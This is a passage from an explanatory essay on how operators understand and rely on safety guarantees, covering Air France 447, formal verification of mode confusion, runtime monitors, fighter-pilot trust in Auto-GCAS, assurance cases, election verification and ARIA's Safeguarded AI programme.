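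The belief that the aircraft couldn't stall is also a poor explanation for the climb that caused the stall. A simulation showed that if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but kept roughly the same altitude. The belief better explains why the pilots didn't correct the error during 54 seconds of warning. The BEA lists the difficulty of understanding alternate law among the possible reasons, without ranking it above the others. That seems right, because the pilots' mental model was plausibly one reason they failed to recover, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have recovered with a better one.

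An accident six months earlier gives clearer evidence of pilots relying on the protection. In November 2008, the crew of an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany improvised a demonstration of the protection against stalling. Blocked angle-of-attack sensors kept the protection from activating, and the crew lost control. Startle can't explain why they began the demonstration. They presumably expected the protection to work and didn't know that one of its conditions had failed.

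### What experience teaches

Long experience may strengthen the belief instead of correcting it. Compare two things a pilot might believe:

- The aircraft can't stall.
- The aircraft can't stall while the computers have reliable measurements.

On any flight with reliable measurements and working protection, both beliefs predict that the aircraft won't stall. By Bayes' rule, a pilot should update the odds between them as follows:

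new odds = old odds × Pr[no stall, if the first is true] / Pr[no stall, if the second is true].

Both probabilities are 1 on such a flight, so the odds don't change. A pilot who starts with even odds still has even odds after a thousand of them. The more experienced co-pilot on flight 447 had 4,479 hours on this type of aircraft, and nearly all of them would have been useless for telling the two beliefs apart.

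People rarely keep both possibilities in mind for that long. They remember the conclusion because they see it confirmed, and forget a condition that never seems to matter. Training can reinforce this. The stall exercises for pilots new to the A320 concentrated on showing how the protections work in normal law, so the pilots saw that the aircraft didn't stall. A warehouse supervisor who has watched a robot stop a thousand times on dry concrete likewise has good evidence that it will stop on a dry floor tomorrow, but none about a wet floor.

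Organisations can make the same mistake. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes, and Air France had begun replacing them. They considered the remaining risk acceptable partly because there was a written procedure for unreliable airspeeds. Yet the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 earlier crews had carried it out. The safety case for the aircraft assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the failure and respond correctly. They often didn't, but this drew little attention because the flights ended safely. Such assumptions about operators are at least as hard to check as assumptions about the machine.

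### Losing track of the mode

Research on mode confusion gives this account some support beyond accident reports. A mode is a state in which an automated system follows a particular set of rules, and mode confusion occurs when operators expect the behaviour of one mode while the system is in another. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combined pilots' experiences of the flight management system, the computer that guides an aircraft along its programmed route, with an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of what it was doing. Researchers in this field treat mode confusion as a problem of how people and machines work together, not simply as carelessness by pilots. Pilots still made mode errors with more advanced automation, in full simulated flights of the A320, which has the same kind of protections as the A330.

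Boeing research described by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) gives an example of a forgotten condition. Some pilots wrongly assume that every mode for controlling climb and descent takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. Some modes do, and a pilot who mostly uses those has little chance to discover that others don't. The display marks each change of mode with a temporary green box, but pilots still miss 30% to 40% of the changes.

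These results apply most directly to the flight director. Before the airspeed readings failed, its bars showed flight 447's pilots how to hold their altitude. When the bars came back, they soon began to show how to maintain a climb, at first of 6,000 feet a minute and later of 1,400. The pilots never called out this change, and the BEA thinks they were probably unaware of it. A pilot who still thought the bars showed how to fly level would have followed them into a climb. One co-pilot did notice the change to alternate law and announced it, but noticing a change of mode isn't enough if people can't recall, under pressure, what the new mode no longer prevents.

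Designers can address part of the problem, for example by using formal methods to find confusing modes in advance or runtime monitors to report which assumption has failed. But operators also need some practice working without the guarantee. From the summer of 2009, Air France gave its Airbus pilots extra simulator sessions that included flying in alternate law at high altitude and responding to a stall warning. The BEA recommended that pilots practise flying in every control law, and that their training include surprises.

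Trainees are hard to surprise because they soon tell each other what to expect. The BEA also based its recommendations on an accident, not on a trial of the new training, so they don't show how long the training's effects last. A warehouse could try something similar at little cost by wetting a closed-off stretch of floor and letting the supervisor watch the robot run into a foam block. The supervisor would then have seen at least one case in which the two beliefs lead to different predictions.

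## Building the guarantee into the interface

Watching a robot skid may correct one wrong belief, but the warehouse would have to repeat the lesson for every new supervisor and every hidden condition. Designers can instead change the machine to make its operators' existing simple belief true, or have it alert them when that belief stops being true.

A computer can check whether such a belief is true. Degani and Heymann did this for an aircraft autopilot in 2002. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) explains a similar method for readers new to formal verification. An analyst describes both the machine and the operator's mental model as state machines, which list the possible states and the events that lead from one to another. A program then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and looks for a point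 where the operator's prediction is wrong.

### A robot with three modes

Suppose the warehouse robot has two buttons and three modes. In dry mode it drives itself at up to 2 m/s. In wet mode it drives itself at up to 1.5 m/s, slow enough for the stopping theorem to hold on a wet floor. In manual mode a worker steers it, and the theorem doesn't apply.

| Current mode | After pressing FLOOR | After pressing MANUAL |
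|---|---|---|
| Dry | Wet | Manual |
| Wet | Dry | Manual |
| Manual | Manual (no effect) | Dry |

The supervisor believes that FLOOR switches the floor setting between dry and wet, that MANUAL switches manual steering on and off, and that neither button affects the other.

If the robot starts in dry mode, the supervisor is never wrong about its speed limit after one or two presses. After three presses, two of the eight possible sequences lead to a mistake. One is FLOOR, MANUAL, MANUAL, in which the supervisor sets the robot for a wet floor, steers it around a pallet and hands back control. The supervisor expects wet mode, but the robot is in dry mode and may drive too fast to stop in time. The other is MANUAL, FLOOR, MANUAL, in which the robot ignores the second press.

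The designer could make the supervisor's belief true by having the robot remember the floor setting and accept changes to it during manual steering. Otherwise someone has to teach the supervisor the real rules, preferably as few as possible.

Suppose the supervisor only has to know whether the robot is protected on a wet floor. The smallest adequate model still has all three modes. The robot is protected in wet mode and unprotected in dry and manual modes, but the FLOOR button turns on the protection in dry mode and does nothing in manual mode. A supervisor who knows only that the robot is unprotected can't predict what the button will do.

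The smaller model works if one rule is changed so that FLOOR switches the robot from manual to wet mode. FLOOR then always toggles the protection, and MANUAL always leaves the robot unprotected. These two rules would fit on a sticker. But a worker who pressed FLOOR while steering would suddenly have a robot that drives itself. If the supervisor also has to know who is steering, the model needs all three modes again.

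Heymann and Degani later published an algorithm for this kind of reduction. An analyst first sorts the machine's states into classes that the operator must tell apart, and the algorithm then merges states within a class wherever the operator's predictions would still be correct. The sorting is a matter of validation, because the algorithm can't determine which distinctions the operator needs, such as who is steering.

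### An altitude limit that disappeared

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude on the autopilot, which armed a function called altitude capture. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. Altitude capture was no longer armed, so nothing limited the climb. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off about 500 feet too high. The only warning that the altitude limit could be lost was that a word had disappeared from a display.

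Rushby assumed the pilot had a simple mental model: once armed, altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot switches it off. A program called Murφ compared this model with a description of the autopilot and found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds.

Rushby already knew about that problem, so what Murφ found next is better evidence for the method. Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same autopilot by hand and suggested a repair, while warning that it might have side effects. When Rushby added the repair to his description, Murφ found that pressing the altitude-hold button would now unexpectedly disarm altitude capture. He corrected this, and Murφ found another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would think the capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change,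 Murφ found no remaining differences.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about altitude capture could flip at any moment, and this produced many errors. He then added a light that showed whether altitude capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With this change, the pilot could correctly predict the effect of each action. But the result assumes the pilot always looks at the light, and real pilots miss many of the mode changes on their displays.

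Rushby says he doesn't know whether his description matches the real MD-88 autopilot. The captain's mistake happened in a realistic simulator, but the later surprises may exist only in the model.

### What the comparison can miss

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) reviewed this work and related methods in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. They found that the methods can reveal rare combinations of events that simulations and tests with people would probably miss. But the number of combinations grows so quickly with the size of the system that analysts have mostly studied small or heavily simplified models. At the time of the review, techniques for systems with continuously changing quantities, such as speed, could handle about six of these quantities.

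Finding out what the operator believes is harder. Researchers have relied on questionnaires, training materials and expert guesses. As the review notes, Norman observed that people have difficulty "running" their mental models. A state machine runs without error, so a system that matches the analyst's state-machine model of the operator may still surprise a real operator.

Javaux made the modelled operator more realistic by starting with everything the operator needs to know and letting the rarely used rules fade. In an autopilot, the faded knowledge led to mode confusion under rare conditions. Pilots may forget the conditions of an aircraft's stall protection in the same way. Rushby suggests a similar check of instruction manuals, in which an analyst turns the manual into a state machine and compares it with the system. This could catch a manual that leaves out a condition, but it wouldn't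 ensure that anyone reads the manual.

These comparisons also leave out attention and stress, which probably mattered on Air France flight 447. Rushby acknowledges that his method doesn't cover operators who have trouble recalling the right mental model or have too much else to attend to.

Bolton and colleagues recommend using formal verification to find possible problems, then running tests with people to see whether those problems occur. This seems the right division of labour, because a verification program can search every sequence of button presses and the tests can show which ones confuse people.

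### Checking assumptions during operation

Designers make these comparisons before anyone uses the machine, so they can't use them to detect that somebody has just mopped the floor. For that, they can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions of a guarantee still hold.

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive such monitors from the model used in the proof. Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller repeatedly measures the water level x and chooses a flow, which is negative if water is leaving. At most ε seconds pass before it chooses again. The proof shows that the level never exceeds the maximum m if the controller never chooses a flow above (m − x)/ε. If the tank has room for half a litre and the next decision could be a second away, the controller may let in at most half a litre per second.

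It would be easy to monitor the safety condition itself, but an alarm that sounds when the tank overflows is too late. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor checks instead whether the model can explain the latest measurements. If the level was x and is x⁺ after t seconds, the main conditions are

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + ft, and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

If a valve sticks, the second condition fails while the tank may still be half empty. (A practical monitor has to allow for small measurement errors.)

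The conditions come from a logical statement closely related to the robot theorems. Those theorems used [α]G, which means that G is true after every run of the program α. The monitor uses ⟨α⟩G, which means that at least one run ends in a state where G is true. Here G is the claim that the variables have the values just measured. Testing this directly could require solving differential equations while the machine is running, so a theorem prover derives simple arithmetic conditions in advance, with a proof that they imply the original statement.

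The method produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out, and replaces a command that the proof doesn't allow.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements with the model, as in the conditions for the tank.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the machine could become unsafe before the next decision if reality departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

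When a check fails, the machine switches to a fallback action, such as braking or closing a valve. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended this approach in *VeriPhy* from models to the programs that run on the machine, and tried the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. Such a robot's safety then depends on whether its physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check.

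### The wet floor again

The warehouse robot's model assumes that its brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s every second. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s when it detects a shelf 2.5 m away, and it starts braking about 1.5 m from the shelf. It measures its speed every tenth of a second. After the first tenth of a second of braking, its speed should be at most 1.8 m/s, but on the wet floor it is 1.9 m/s, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The robot is then about 1.3 m from the shelf and needs about 1.8 m to stop, so it will hit the shelf even though the monitor correctly detected the failed assumption.

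Mitsch and Platzer designed the prediction monitor because a model monitor may react too late. But to protect the robot on wet floors, the prediction monitor would have to allow for brakes half as strong as those in the model. Without a way to tell in advance which floors are wet, it would have to keep the robot below about 1.79 m/s everywhere. This would slow the warehouse's deliveries even on dry days.

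Even then, the protection would depend on the new assumption that braking never falls below 1 m/s². Spilled oil could violate it. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit.

A cheaper approach would be for the robot to measure its braking at each routine stop at a shelf and limit itself to 1.5 m/s after a weak stop. This would detect a floor that is wet throughout but not a fresh puddle between two stops.

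None of these monitors would protect a worker who walks into the robot's path, because the stopping theorem doesn't cover moving people. An operator who believes that the monitor detects every danger is again crediting the system with protection it doesn't provide.

### What an alarm should tell the operator

A monitor's raw output is a failed inequality, such as "speed 1.9, expected at most 1.8". Mitsch and Platzer leave the diagnosis of causes to other work, but a supervisor needs one, as the pilots of flight 447 did. An alarm for the robot might read:

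"Brakes weaker than expected. The floor may be wet or the brakes worn. Speed limited to 1.5 m/s. Check both before restoring full speed."

The alarm lists two possible causes because the monitor's measurements are the same for both. The supervisor can look at the floor to see which one it is. The alarm also states what the robot is doing about the problem and that full speed won't return by itself.

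If no alarm sounds, the supervisor will probably assume that the guarantee holds, although the robot may not have tested its brakes for some time. A line such as "brakes last tested 12 minutes ago" would show when the last test took place, though nobody has studied how well such wordings work. Too many alarms would be as bad as too few, since the supervisor will learn to ignore a monitor that reacts to every small measurement error.

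Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison analyzed a pump that delivers medicine into a patient's vein. The pump's screen was supposed to show one of three messages whenever medicine was flowing, and only then. Using a model checker, they found that pressing a function key could replace the message while medicine was still flowing. A nurse sees the screen but not the pump's internal state, so proving that the two always match may matter as much as proving that the pump works.

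### Showing what is still possible

A display can also translate a guarantee into a range of permitted actions. NASA's DAIDALUS software does this for people who fly unmanned aircraft from the ground and can't see other traffic from a window. It calculates which headings, speeds and altitudes would bring the aircraft too close to another one, and the pilot's display shows them as coloured bands. NASA researchers have formally verified the core of the algorithms, but the pilot doesn't need to understand the algorithms to avoid the bands. The calculation assumes that the other aircraft keeps its present course, so the bands can change quickly if it turns.

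After a weak stop, the warehouse robot's speed dial could similarly show a red band above 1.79 m/s, so the supervisor could choose a safe speed without knowing the formula. Bands make it easier to act correctly but don't show the reason for the limit. Operators therefore also need to know what to do when the underlying data fail and the bands disappear, as the speed limits did on flight 447.

Sometimes no permitted action will do what the operator wants. Raman and colleagues built a robot system that takes instructions in English, translates them into temporal logic and tries to construct a controller guaranteed to carry them out. If no such controller exists, the system explains in English which instructions make one impossible.

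Suppose the warehouse supervisor tells the robot to fetch a shelf from aisle 4 and never to enter an aisle with a person in it. The instructions don't contradict each other, but someone could stay in aisle 4 all day, so no controller can guarantee the delivery. "I can't do that" would tell the supervisor very little. If the robot instead explained how the two instructions could conflict, the supervisor could change one of them before the robot set off.

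Researchers have put much more effort into producing verification results than into studying how operators use them. Israelsen counts verification among the methods intended to help people trust a system appropriately. He adds that many researchers design these methods without treating trust formally, so it is unclear how well the methods work in practice.

### Fighter pilots and the ground

The US Air Force has unusually long experience of operators working with an automatic protection. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high acceleration. Like the Airbus protection against stalling, its protection isn't stated as a published theorem.

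For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about the system. The pilots cared most about false alarms, since a system that took control during a normal low pass would interfere with their work. The developers had therefore asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort, which showed how long the system must wait to avoid being a nuisance. The system's "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground.

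The developers also made the system's behaviour easy to predict. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, as pilots learn to do. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will take over. The pilot can therefore see the boundary of the protection before reaching it, which flight 447's pilots could not.

Researchers then followed ordinary F-16 pilots for three years. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) published first-year results in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, and Lyons (2021) summarised all three years in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

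| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

(The last column seems to give the share of pilots who had experienced an activation.) In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. Trust rose as pilots heard about colleagues it had saved, and a video of it rescuing a student became "kind of legendary". Pilots also practised with a related function that performs a recovery on request, so they knew how the manoeuvre felt.

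Stories and experience apparently persuaded pilots more than technical evidence did. Air University, an Air Force institution, reported an early count of four pilots saved since 2014. Such rescues are good evidence that the system works, but pilots can learn little from them about when it fails.

The developers designed Auto-GCAS so that it would have prevented up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. This figure assumes that pilots will go on flying as they did before they had the system, but having it could change how they fly. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who thought it would always save them might fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to take greater risks near the ground.

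The danger is easy to exaggerate. If the system catches 98% of potential crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many before accidents returned to their old level. But dives that pilots attempt because they trust the system may differ from those in the accident records, so the system may catch a smaller share of them. If it caught only 80%, five times as many potential crashes would be enough to bring accidents back to the old level.

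By the third year, the Air Force had incorporated the chevrons into training and operations for strafing, in which pilots dive towards a target on the ground and fire at it. This may be a sensible use of a cue that shows when to pull up, or an early form of the reliance that Lyons and colleagues warned about. The study measured how much pilots trusted the system but not how low they flew, so it can't show which is true. Fewer pilots also took part each year, and those who remained may have liked the system more.

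More recent work focuses more on what operators do. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes research on helping fighter pilots divide their attention between an autonomous autopilot and their other tasks. That is a better goal than high trust, because a pilot can give an autopilot too much attention as well as too little.

Cars provide some evidence of how attention changes with use. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial with 29 drivers whose cars could help with steering and speed. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with this system on than when driving manually, although the pattern differed between groups. A survey of trust would have missed this change or led researchers to treat it as a success.

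## Relying on certifiers, courts and experts

Designers add displays and alarms so that operators can use a guarantee correctly, but arguably operators don't need to understand it. People drive across bridges without checking the engineer's calculations and take medicines without reading the trials. They need to know whom to trust and the limits of use, such as the weight limit posted at a bridge or the dose on a packet.

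This argument is strong because a driver who tried to check the bridge would probably do it badly, and would have less reason to trust the result than to trust the engineer. The same goes for formal specifications, which people in the experiments often misjudged. A sign showing the weight limit may also work better than an explanation, because a lorry driver who knows nothing about steel can compare the limit with the lorry's weight and turn round if the lorry is too heavy.

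People trust bridges and drugs because of their track records as well as the experts behind them. Engineers have built many similar bridges, and collapses are widely reported. Doctors report side effects after a drug goes on sale, so regulators can change the dose or withdraw the drug. A new robot with a proof has no such record, and somebody still has to turn its theorem into a limit as simple as the weight limit on a bridge. Buyers of the VIPER chip also relied on experts, some of whom were selling it.

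### From a proof to a manual

In several industries, certifiers ask the developer for an assurance case, which is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. A proof can support some of these claims but rarely all of them.

Suppose a certifier must decide whether the warehouse robot will avoid stationary obstacles in a particular building. The stopping theorem reduces this question to claims about the brakes, the reaction time, the sensor and the floor. The developer might offer the following evidence and instructions.

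| Claim | Evidence | Instruction in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| On a dry floor, the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s every second | In 50 test stops with a 400 kg load, the weakest braking was 2.3 m/s² | Load no more than 400 kg. Repeat the test every month. |
| The robot starts braking within 0.5 s | The slowest of 10,000 timed reactions took 0.4 s | Install no other software on the robot. |
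| The sensor detects every stationary obstacle within 2.5 m | Tests with shelves, pallets and dark cardboard | Wipe the sensor before each shift. |
| When the floor is wet, the robot is in wet mode, which limits it to 1.5 m/s | None | Switch to wet mode before mopping. |

A supervisor could follow this manual without having heard of the theorem. But the instruction about mopping looks as well supported as the others, and only someone who reads the whole case will notice that nobody has checked whether people follow it.

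The company could train the cleaners and hope that they remember, or it could keep the mops behind a door that switches every robot to wet mode when opened. The claim would then depend on a switch, which engineers can test, and the cleaners wouldn't need to know anything about braking. Spilled oil would still be a problem, because oil can spill without anyone opening the door.

The manual also leaves out the reasons for its limits. A supervisor who thinks the 400 kg limit protects the motor may allow 450 kg for one short trip. Adding "because heavier loads weaken the brakes" might prevent this.

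Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for a strict form of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want each step of reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be. Most of the remaining doubt is then about the evidence, so reviewers know where to look. They also want developers to write down every reason they can think of why the case might be wrong, and answer each one. Bloomfield and Rushby call these reasons "defeaters". One example is that a cleaner might forget about wet mode. They consider a case good enough when no credible new information would change the decision.

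Searching for defeaters suits mathematical guarantees well, since a theorem's assumptions list places to look. But that list omits dangers outside the specification, such as a worker who walks into the robot's path.

Certifiers also want to know how confident they should be in a finished case, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). Most proponents had shown only that their technique gave a plausible answer in an example, and had not tested it in experiments or on historical cases. Graydon and Holloway constructed other examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help approve a critical system.

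Suppose, for example, that an assessor of the robot's case is 99% confident in each of the first three claims and, for lack of evidence, puts the claim about wet mode at 50%. The average, 87%, looks high, but all four claims have to be true, and if they are independent, the probability of that is only 49%. Both figures depend on the made-up 50%. A certifier would learn more from being told that nobody has checked whether the cleaners use wet mode. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree, and have argued in later work that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

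No method helps much if the people writing the safety case have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible for it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. The crew had relied on the experts, as people do when they cross a bridge.

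### Checking an election without expertise

A German court has ruled that approval by experts isn't enough for elections. In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. These machines stored the votes only electronically and printed the totals at the end of the day. A federal technical institute had tested samples and the interior ministry had approved the design. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing the company's trade secrets.

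Two citizens challenged the use of the voting machines. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the use of the machines had been unconstitutional because citizens could not check the essential steps of the election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court let the election result stand and did not decide whether the machines met the technical rules.

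The judges based this requirement on three principles of the German constitution. In a democracy, voters hand power to a parliament, so they must be able to check for themselves that this happened properly. The state's duty to run elections correctly doesn't replace that check. In a republic, elections and their monitoring are the joint concern of all citizens. The rule of law requires that citizens can see what state bodies do.

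They also compared the risks of paper and machine voting. Falsifying a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas someone who alters the program in a voting machine can change every vote cast on it. A mistake in software that many machines share can affect them all. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that someone with brief training could swap a Nedap machine's memory chip in less than five minutes. The ministry replied that no election method is absolutely secure and that paper has similar risks.

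The judges found that a certifier could not adequately replace the citizen's own check. A display that confirms the vote requires the voter to trust the program behind it. Only specialists can evaluate official tests or published source code, and they do so long before election day. The judges accepted machines that print each vote on paper for the voter to inspect, and scanners that count ballots marked by hand. Faster results and fewer accidental errors did not justify giving up the check. Postal voting also restricts public monitoring, but the judges allowed it because it enables more people to vote. According to *Voting machines*, a page from Germany's federal returning officer, the 2005 Bundestag election was the last in which voting machines could be used.

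Paper ballots can meet the ruling's standard even though nobody can watch every polling station. A voter who watches one count has to rely on strangers for the rest, but almost any adult could be one of those strangers, so a cheat can't know who will be watching. Certification depends on a few people whom voters can't replace, and in an election, the government that appoints them has a stake in the result. By contrast, a ministry that approves a warehouse robot gains nothing if the robot hits someone. The case for the German principle is therefore strongest where certifiers could benefit from a wrong answer.

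### Votes that anyone can verify

Cryptographic voting is a good test of the ruling because anyone may verify the count, but few people can follow the mathematics. One such system, Helios, is open-source and runs in a web browser. According to Carleton College's *Helios Cryptography*, Helios adds up the votes while they are still encrypted, and several trustees then decrypt only the total.

The encryption works as follows. The system publishes a number g and a key h = gˣ, where x is secret and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To cast a vote m, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the voter's browser picks a random number r and publishes the pair

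(gʳ, gᵐhʳ).

Nobody who lacks x can feasibly tell whether m is 0 or 1. But anyone can multiply all the pairs together, which gives

(gᴿ, gᴹhᴿ),

where R is the sum of the random numbers and M is the number of "yes" votes. Since hᴿ is the same as gᴿ raised to the power x, whoever knows x can divide it out. This leaves gᴹ, and trying 0, 1, 2 and so on reveals M.

Three trustees can each hold a secret number, with x as the sum of the three, so that no one person has to be trusted with x. Each trustee raises gᴿ to the power of their own number, and the product of the three results is hᴿ. Nobody has to assemble x or decrypt an individual ballot. The browser also publishes a proof that m is 0 or 1, and each trustee publishes a proof that they did their part of the decryption correctly. Anyone with suitable software can check these proofs and repeat the multiplication.

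Voters can test whether the browser encrypts their votes correctly. After it encrypts a ballot, a voter can ask to see r, the random number used, check the encryption with other software, discard that ballot and start again. Software that alters votes can't predict which ballots voters will test. If it altered 1% of ballots and 300 voters each tested one, the chance that none of them would find an altered ballot is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

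Such a system fully answers one of the German judges' objections, because its proofs concern the votes people actually cast, not a sample machine that an institute examined years earlier. It only partly answers the objection about expertise, because checking the proofs still takes special knowledge. Voters who lack it can choose who checks for them, such as a political party or a university, which is better than having to accept the ministry's choice.

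The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether technical methods other than those it described could meet its standard. But it ruled out storing votes only electronically, so an election held entirely in a browser would probably not meet the standard.

### The election that cryptographers had to repeat

Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) can follow this mathematics better than almost anyone. The IACR (2025) announced a Helios election for three directors and four officers, with voting from 13 October to 14 November. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and decryption required all three parts of the key.

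One trustee lost their decryption key. In a statement that Gutmann (2025) copied to a cryptography mailing list (*When your security is too secure*), the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could now obtain the result. It started a new election, this time requiring only two of the three keys (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

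The mathematics had worked, since nobody, including the association, could read the votes without all three keys. But the design assumed that every trustee would still have their key when voting closed. The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude, and heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

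To estimate their tradeoff roughly, suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 2% chance of being willing to misuse it, independently of the others.

| Keys needed | Elections lost, per million | Elections in which enough trustees would collude, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 58,808 | 8 |
| 2 of 3 | 1,184 | 1,184 |
| 3 of 5 | 78 | 78 |

With the new rule, a lost result is about 50 times less likely, but collusion is 148 times more likely. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed requiring three keys out of five, which makes both failures less likely than two out of three does but needs two more trustees. These comparisons use invented percentages, and the right choice depends on which failure the members fear more.

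These operators needed a backup and a routine. A better explanation of the guarantee would not have saved the election, because they presumably understood it about as well as anyone could. Ben Adida, who created Helios, told the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers", as quoted in Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem*. The association also promised its trustees written procedures, according to the news site DIGIT.

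The failure was at least obvious, since the election page showed that one trustee's key was missing. Members could vote again until 20 December, the date given in CyberMaterial's *Cryptographers void election after key loss*. The German judges were more worried about errors that nobody would notice.

### Who would check the specification of a safe AI?

Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of dangerous AI systems to bear the burden of showing that those systems are safe. Critical infrastructure already has to meet strict standards, and they argue that AI systems posing comparable risks should meet equally strict ones. A computer could check the proofs, but someone would also have to check the world model and the specification, which for a general-purpose AI might have to cover biology, economics and human behaviour.

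In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that researchers won't soon have models detailed enough to prove much about the most serious threats. He adds that nobody can verify a proof about a physical machine from a distance, because someone has to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it, to confirm that it matches the model.

A model can leave out detail and still be safe to use if it allows for everything that could actually happen. The proof of passive safety for robots, for example, assumes nothing about how people move except a top speed. This works because engineers can measure how fast people walk. Nobody has a comparable limit on how much a persuasive chatbot could change its users' beliefs, so Dickson's objection is much stronger for chatbots than for robots.

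Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59m on Safeguarded AI, a programme set up to put the proposal into practice. Its 2024 plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Dalrymple, the programme's first director, explained why the plan changed in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ordinary AI models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the abilities the programme needed to arrive without its help, and ARIA cancelled an £18m project to develop them.

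ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. As of December 2026, ARIA is giving a total of £22m to eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

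Ammann writes in the revised thesis that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and audit. The programme is developing software to help a small team do this by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann also wants the people a system affects to deliberate about acceptable risks, so that specifications come close to what they would endorse on reflection.

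These aims will be hard to combine, because most people would be deliberating about a paraphrase and would have to trust the auditors' word that it matches the specification.

Ammann also shares part of Dickson's concern. A regulator who accepts a company's safety case needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the company's actual system. This will matter more if regulators come to rely on safety cases for advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sets out to rethink the foundations of that practice.

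The most concrete arrangement for checking is in ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). ARIA concedes that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. One team therefore spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent team that has had access to all the work spends a week trying to break it. No organisation may do both jobs. In the eighth week the builders study the results and choose their next target. ARIA also wants people who run critical infrastructure to help get the specifications right.

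Here experts are still checking experts, which would not satisfy the German judges, but the attackers have a strong incentive to find what the builders missed. Helios relies on the same idea in its assumption that trustees come from opposing or neutral sides. People who know the work can contribute in a different way, because they are more likely than a logician to know what a model has left out. In one of the programme's earlier projects, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

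The call covers only attacks on the behaviour of code, and excludes deceived staff, compromised suppliers and misconfigured systems. ARIA estimates that its approach could address 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

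## Measuring whether a guarantee has been understood

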